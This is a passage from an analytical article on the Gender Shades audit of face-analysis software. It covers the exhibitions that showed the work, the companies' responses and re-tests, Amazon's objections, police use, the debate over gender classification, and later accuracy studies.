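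According to both pages, Buolamwini and Gebru created "the first training data set that contains all skin color types". This confuses a training set with a test set. Software learns from a training set, and developers then measure its performance on a test set of examples it has not seen. They keep the two separate because software tested on its own training pictures could score well by memorising them. The parliamentary portraits were a test set, and Ars Electronica correctly calls them a benchmark two sentences earlier. The claim to be first is also doubtful, because older benchmarks included darker-skinned people too, though very few.

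The same text describes the task as "facial recognition of gender", which conflates gender classification with face identification. It also gives an odd reason for creating the dataset, which is that neural networks can already detect melanoma as well as experts and that skin colour is crucial to that process. Buolamwini built the dataset to test face software, and its portraits of politicians would be of little use for detecting skin cancer.

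Ars Electronica attributes the unfair results partly to faulty or incomplete training data. Many researchers would find that explanation plausible, but the audit couldn't establish it because none of the three companies had described its training data. A visitor could learn a good general lesson about data but wrongly conclude that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested this explanation.

### Among the mugshots in New York

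In New York, the curator Elizabeth Breiner put Buolamwini's work at the end of a history of judging criminals by their faces. Her exhibition *The Criminal Type* ran at the non-profit gallery apexart from 7 September to 26 October 2019, according to apexart's *Images for The Criminal Type*. It began with nineteenth-century criminology, including Cesare Lombroso's theory that criminals are born with recognisable features and the front-and-side police portraits that Alphonse Bertillon standardised. It then showed contemporary artists' work on mugshots. Paolo Cirio, for instance, blurred arrest photographs published by websites that charged people to remove them.

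Buolamwini had two videos in the show, both dated 2018, running 3 minutes 32 seconds and 4 minutes 59 seconds. Collector Daily's *The Criminal Type @Apexart* names only the poem film. The other was probably the Gender Shades explainer, given its date. The reviewer thought the poem film brought the show back to its starting point, because both the old criminologists and the new software sort people by how closely they resemble an abstract model.

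That comparison fits the sorting, but it fits the purpose less well. Lombroso thought a face revealed a person's character, whereas the products in the audit only guessed gender. In her exhibition essay for apexart, Breiner makes a more direct link to policing, citing Buolamwini's warning about police searches of face databases. Those searches use face identification, so the videos couldn't show how often they fail. Breiner also compares software that predicts reoffending with the theories of Lombroso and Francis Galton. But the software she cites scores defendants on a series of personal characteristics, and her essay doesn't suggest that it analyses their faces.

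Two prints by Galton hung in the same gallery. His composites are precursors of the average faces in Gender Shades, a connection that neither Breiner nor Collector Daily mentions.

### Four videos in Amsterdam, and the Barbican tour

Nxt Museum in Amsterdam, whose first exhibition opened on 29 August 2020, gives the clearest account of what it showed. Its listing for *The Coded Gaze* includes four videos by the Algorithmic Justice League: *The Coded Gaze*, *Gender Shades*, *AI, Ain't I A Woman?* and *Voicing Erasure*, a collectively read poem about speech recognition. Visitors could see both the statistics in the explainer *Gender Shades* and the wrong labels given to particular women in the poem film *AI, Ain't I A Woman?*.

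The museum also gives the most accurate short account of the audit. Its text names the three companies and says that their software identified gender more accurately for male faces than for female ones, and least accurately for darker female faces. The text is less careful about the poem film, presenting it as real-world examples of the same research even though some of the film's labels come from software that the audit didn't test.

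Artdaily announced the series as a Dutch premiere. That may be true of the four videos as a set, but the Barbican's exhibition had already been to the Dutch city of Groningen, probably with the poem film. The Groningen run began on 6 December 2019 and ended on 6 May 2020 according to Universal Everything, or 16 August according to TEO Exhibitions. The show then went to Liverpool in 2021, Guangzhou in 2022, A Coruña in 2022–23 and Barcelona from October 2023 to March 2024.

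Buolamwini's display remained part of the touring exhibition. *AI* (2024), a presentation by the Barbican's touring arm, Barbican Immersive, lists it as "Gender Shades and Mask", without naming the poem. The last stop on Universal Everything's list closed on 17 March 2024. The Barbican also advertises the exhibition for hire on its web page *AI*, which includes Buolamwini among the artists but gives no dates or venues for 2025 or 2026.

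### Who got the credit

Gebru co-wrote the 2018 paper, but most of these venues didn't mention her. The Barbican's press release attributes the research to Buolamwini alone. In the catalogue essay, she writes in the first person about launching the project and testing the companies' systems. This is accurate for her earlier master's thesis, but Gebru deserves some of the credit for the published paper. It is reasonable to name only Buolamwini for the poem film, as apexart's *The Criminal Type* does in its list of artists.

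Ars Electronica gives fuller credit on its festival page, which names both Buolamwini and Gebru in the heading, cites their paper and includes a biography of each. The museum's page and the festival's picture archive name both at the top but list only Buolamwini in the credits.

Nxt Museum leaves Gebru out of its description of the research behind Gender Shades. It does name Allison Koenecke, whose research led to *Voicing Erasure*, a poem about whether it is acceptable to erase women's contributions.

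## How companies, researchers and critics responded, 2018–2026

Buolamwini sent her results to the three companies in December 2017, before the paper came out. Buolamwini and Gebru posted the replies on the project's page. IBM didn't dispute the findings. It said it had spent the previous nine months on a new version of its software, trained on different data, and would release it within weeks. Microsoft said it had already taken steps to improve accuracy, but gave no figures. Face++ had not answered by 6 February 2018.

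IBM said it had been working on a better version of its facial-analysis software for nine months. If so, it started in the spring of 2017, while Buolamwini was still running her tests and before IBM had seen her results.

The three companies' positions were much the same a year later. In Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019), IBM described a "very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini. Microsoft declined to comment, and Megvii, which owns Face++, didn't immediately reply.

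### The same portraits, fifteen months later

In August 2018, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the parliamentary portraits through the three products again. They added Amazon, which was selling its Rekognition software to police, and Kairos, a small company whose chief executive had responded publicly to the audit. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, report large improvements by the three companies in the original audit and poor results for the two newcomers:

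| | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All five still did worst on darker-skinned women. IBM had published a much lower error rate for its new version, 3.46% on this group, but it had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer, as did a team mostly from IBM's own research division that tested the August 2018 version on a similar set of portraits. That team's paper, *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018), reports 82.5% accuracy on darker-skinned women, an error rate of 17.5%.

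The companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had named did better than Amazon and Kairos, which they had not named, as one would expect if public naming works. But nobody had run this test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so those two may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. They also make a poor control group because there are only two of them and each was picked for a particular reason. Kairos knew about the audit and still misclassified more than one in five darker-skinned women. Companies may act only when someone publishes their own results, or Kairos, a small company, may have needed more time.

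IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is more direct evidence of its influence. The audit probably affected when they released the updates and which groups they checked, though it's impossible to know how much the systems would have improved without it.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon attacked the re-test the day after it came out. Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called the paper misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. His main complaint was that it tested facial analysis, which includes guessing gender, but drew conclusions about facial recognition, which matches faces. *Note to Press* (2019), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, made the same complaint about the news coverage.

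Wood was right to separate facial analysis from facial recognition, but he also said that they use completely different technology. At least 25 AI researchers disagreed in an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, according to Metz and Singer in *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology*. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award. They argued that the tasks are closely related and that developers can train facial analysis on recognition datasets, so bias in one is "cause for concern in the other", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*. That seems fair, because bad results on one task are a reason to test the other, though they can't replace that test.

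Wood also objected that the paper didn't state a confidence threshold, the score below which a customer ignores the software's answer. Amazon recommended a 99% threshold to police for matching faces, but Wood didn't name a recommended threshold for gender. Buolamwini answered that software can give wrong answers high confidence scores and that many customers leave the default settings alone, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Muthukumar and colleagues' findings on IBM's software support her first point. It gave extremely high scores to its gender labels for almost all darker-skinned women, including many it labelled as men. On her second point, a sheriff's office that used Rekognition told the news site Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold."

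Wood's complaint about timing was stronger. Amazon had updated Rekognition in November 2018, after the re-test but before its publication, so the 31.4% error rate may have been out of date when people read it. Buolamwini replied that some customers keep using old versions, and asked how many had switched.

Amazon's own test of the new version used 12,000 pictures, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. Wood reported no significant difference in gender accuracy between the groups, but he published neither the error rates nor the pictures. He also said that Amazon had compared photos from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and got no false matches at the 99% threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones, and Wood didn't say how many true matches the test missed.

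### Police sales and product withdrawals

IBM removed its face features from its public service in September 2019. Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall after the re-test. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) present both moves as reactions to the audits. The timing fits, but the only evidence they cite is IBM's release notes and Kairos's price list, so the motive is mostly their inference. They also point out that large customers may go on using a product that outside auditors can no longer easily test.

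In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer, IBM said it would leave the facial recognition market. Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to police until Congress regulated it.

The protests were probably the immediate cause of the companies' decisions. All three acted in the same month, more than two years after the audit, and Amazon had spent 2019 defending its police sales. The Algorithmic Justice League itself says the decisions came "in the wake of the murder of George Floyd" and of growing opposition to biometric surveillance. Opponents did draw some of their arguments from Gender Shades. Shareholders cited it in a letter asking Amazon to stop selling to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies, including the FBI.

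Microsoft later announced that it would retire gender classification in 2023. The League quotes the company's explanation, which covers software that "purports to infer" emotional states, age, smiles, facial hair and make-up as well as gender. Unequal error rates can't have been the whole reason, since by August 2018 Microsoft's classifier was wrong about only 0.5% of the audit's faces. Dropping the feature was closer to what critics of gender classification had asked for than to a fix for the errors the audit had measured.

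### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The Algorithmic Justice League later gave him its first Gender Shades Justice Award, and people often mention his case alongside the audit.

The software that led police to Williams identified faces, so whether it would have labelled him male or female had no bearing on the mistake. The audit's worst results were also for darker-skinned women, not men. When the audit came out, MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems* suggested that the same bias "probably" affected other face tasks, but this needed separate tests.

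In 2019, the standards agency NIST evaluated 189 face-matching algorithms. In one-to-one matching, where software checks whether two pictures show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), submitted to a House committee, also cites a government-backed study of 11 commercial recognition systems. The study found that how much light a person's skin reflects affected accuracy more than any other trait, and that the systems were slower and less accurate on darker skin.

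Police searches are harder than one-to-one matching because every extra face in the gallery adds a chance of a false match. Buolamwini cites a "false-positive" rate of 91% for South Wales Police in 2017 and 2018, meaning that 91% of the software's matches were wrong, not that it misidentified 91% of passers-by. When few people in a crowd are wanted, even fairly accurate software can produce mostly false alarms. The figure isn't broken down by race, so it is evidence about policing with this software but not about bias.

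### Should software guess gender at all?

Os Keyes, who studies technology and gender, argued in 2018 that automatic gender recognition is itself harmful. Keyes reviewed research on the technology and found that it treated gender as binary 95% of the time, according to Owens and colleagues. Better training data wouldn't solve this. In Keyes's words, "a trans-inclusive system for non-consensually defining someone's gender is a contradiction". Buolamwini gave examples of the possible harm in her testimony, including an advertisement that publicly misgenders someone and a door that won't let them into a public toilet.

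Buolamwini and Gebru had used two gender labels because the products did, and had called the binary reductionist. That explains their method but doesn't fully answer Keyes, because the audit gave companies a reason to improve software that Keyes thinks nobody should build. By 2020, they had largely accepted this objection, writing with Raji and others in *Saving Face* that gender classification can do harm even when the label is correct, and that improving it "may not be the most ethical focus". The audit is still useful to people who want to abolish such software, because it showed that the products made errors even when judged by their own two labels.

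### Skin tone, hair and make-up

Muthukumar and colleagues asked whether dark skin itself caused the errors. The terms of the original portraits didn't allow them to use the images, so they collected 1,204 similar portraits from the same six parliaments. They then lightened or darkened only the skin in each portrait and ran the new versions through IBM's classifier.

Changing the skin tone in the photos barely changed most scores. Lightening the skin of 212 darker-skinned women corrected the label for five of them with a simple brightness shift, and for nine with a slower method that gave more realistic pictures. Darkening the skin of the 296 lighter-skinned women produced at most two new errors. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type alone has a minimal effect.

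That is a little too strong. By their count, the classifier had mislabelled only 33 of the darker-skinned women, so nine corrections would be about a quarter of the errors. Lightening a finished picture also can't restore detail lost to underexposure, so dark skin could still cause errors because of how the camera exposes it.

They next looked at hair. The classifier was correct for 75% of darker-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair. For lighter-skinned women, the figures were 90% and 99.5%. Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women, at 72% compared with 46%, but this explains only part of the gap. Based on these figures, if only 46% of the darker-skinned women had had short hair, accuracy for them would have been about 84% instead of 80%, still well below the 95% for lighter-skinned women. The gap also remained in other classifiers that were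 given only faces with the hair cropped out.

Finally, they trained a classifier on celebrity photographs and searched for the smallest part of each picture that it still labelled female or male. For women, it relied on lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up. They suggested that software trained on mostly light-skinned celebrities wearing make-up learns to associate women with a narrow range of looks. That is plausible, but they didn't alter anyone's lips or make-up to see whether the label changed, and the classifier they tested wasn't the one IBM sold.

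The audit's main finding still holds. Buolamwini and Gebru had written that skin might not be the full cause, and a darker-skinned woman gets the wrong label whether the software is reacting to her skin or her hair. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. If Muthukumar and colleagues are right, adding darker faces to the training data won't be enough unless those faces also vary in hairstyle, make-up and profession.

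### Accurate surveillance

Buolamwini warned in the Barbican catalogue that accurate software can still be abused. She had said the same when the audit came out and repeated it to Amazon in *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing* (2019). Her testimony cites The Intercept's report that IBM gave New York police tools to search video for people by skin tone. Greater accuracy would make such a tool more useful for racial profiling.

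Joy Buolamwini wrote on the project's page in 2018 that police shouldn't use facial-analysis systems that nobody had publicly audited for accuracy across demographic groups, and that citizens should decide whether their towns use the technology at all. In May 2019, she asked Congress for a moratorium on police adoption until it had regulated the technology.

The 2018 condition has a weakness on its own, because a company could pass an accuracy audit and present the result as permission to sell. Another statement to the House Oversight Committee warned that narrow standards could become "checkbox certification". Raji and colleagues, including Buolamwini, agreed. After several proposed laws and their supporting memos recommended audits like Gender Shades as a condition for approving the technology or for a moratorium, the researchers objected that an audit can justify stopping a product but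 can't by itself justify using one.

### Consent and narrow fixes

*Saving Face* also asks whether companies fix only what auditors test. In October 2019, Raji and colleagues tested three companies' software on 1,600 pictures of 80 celebrities. Software from Microsoft and Amazon, which auditors had already named, labelled gender correctly in 99.9% and 99.8% of the pictures. Software from Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, was correct in 86.0%, and was 19 points less accurate on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But when estimating age, Microsoft's and Amazon's programs were each about 29 points less accurate on darker-skinned women than on their best group.

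The improvements in gender classification extended beyond the parliamentary portraits, but not to age estimation. The test can't rule out other explanations. Celebrity photographs are widely available online and may have been in the training data. The darker-skinned women were also five years older on average than the lighter-skinned women, which could affect the age estimates.

The search for more varied faces created problems of its own. After the audit, IBM built a collection called Diversity in Faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them. A start-up made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for access to millions of citizens' faces. Auditors have a milder version of the problem. The celebrity source had few Black people in it, so a balanced test set had to use a larger share of their pictures. A picture of a Black celebrity was twice as likely to be included as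 a picture of a white celebrity.

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark raised privacy-law problems even though it used official portraits. The League's withdrawal of the benchmark respects the people shown but makes the audit harder to check, and nobody can test a new product on the original outputs. A determined company could still collect the portraits again, as IBM's researchers had already done.

### Newer products and current uses

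Between December 2022 and May 2023, Owens and colleagues tested four systems on 1,492 photographs. They couldn't include Microsoft's or IBM's, which were no longer publicly available. Overall accuracy was 98.4% for Amazon, 96.3% for Kairos, 93.2% for Face++ and 72.5% for DeepFace, a freely available program. All four systems had their highest error rate on Black women. DeepFace labelled only 20% of them correctly, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

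Face++ made no mistakes on men, so its overall accuracy implies about 100 errors among some 820 women, or 12%. In 2018, it had been wrong about only 4% of the darker-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits, the group on which it did worst. Its improvement may have been partly specific to those portraits, but the comparison is rough because the later photographs showed neutral expressions and Face++ may have changed its software in between.

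Chatbots that accept photographs have since become common, and people can ask them about a person's gender without using a dedicated classifier. Neither the 2018 audit nor these later tests show how often these chatbots are wrong, or which people they are wrong about.

Teachers use Gender Shades to show how to prove discrimination and to introduce the debate about police searches. *Case Study*, a classroom exercise from the City University of New York, has students examine the audit's benchmark and error rates, then study the arrests of Williams and of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2023. It asks them to trace a chain from "a benchmark error rate to a wrongful arrest". This task could easily mislead students, because the audit did not measure the kind of error that led to those arrests. But the exercise also has them look for the points at which police could have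 caught the false match, and consider what harm a system that worked perfectly on every face could still do.
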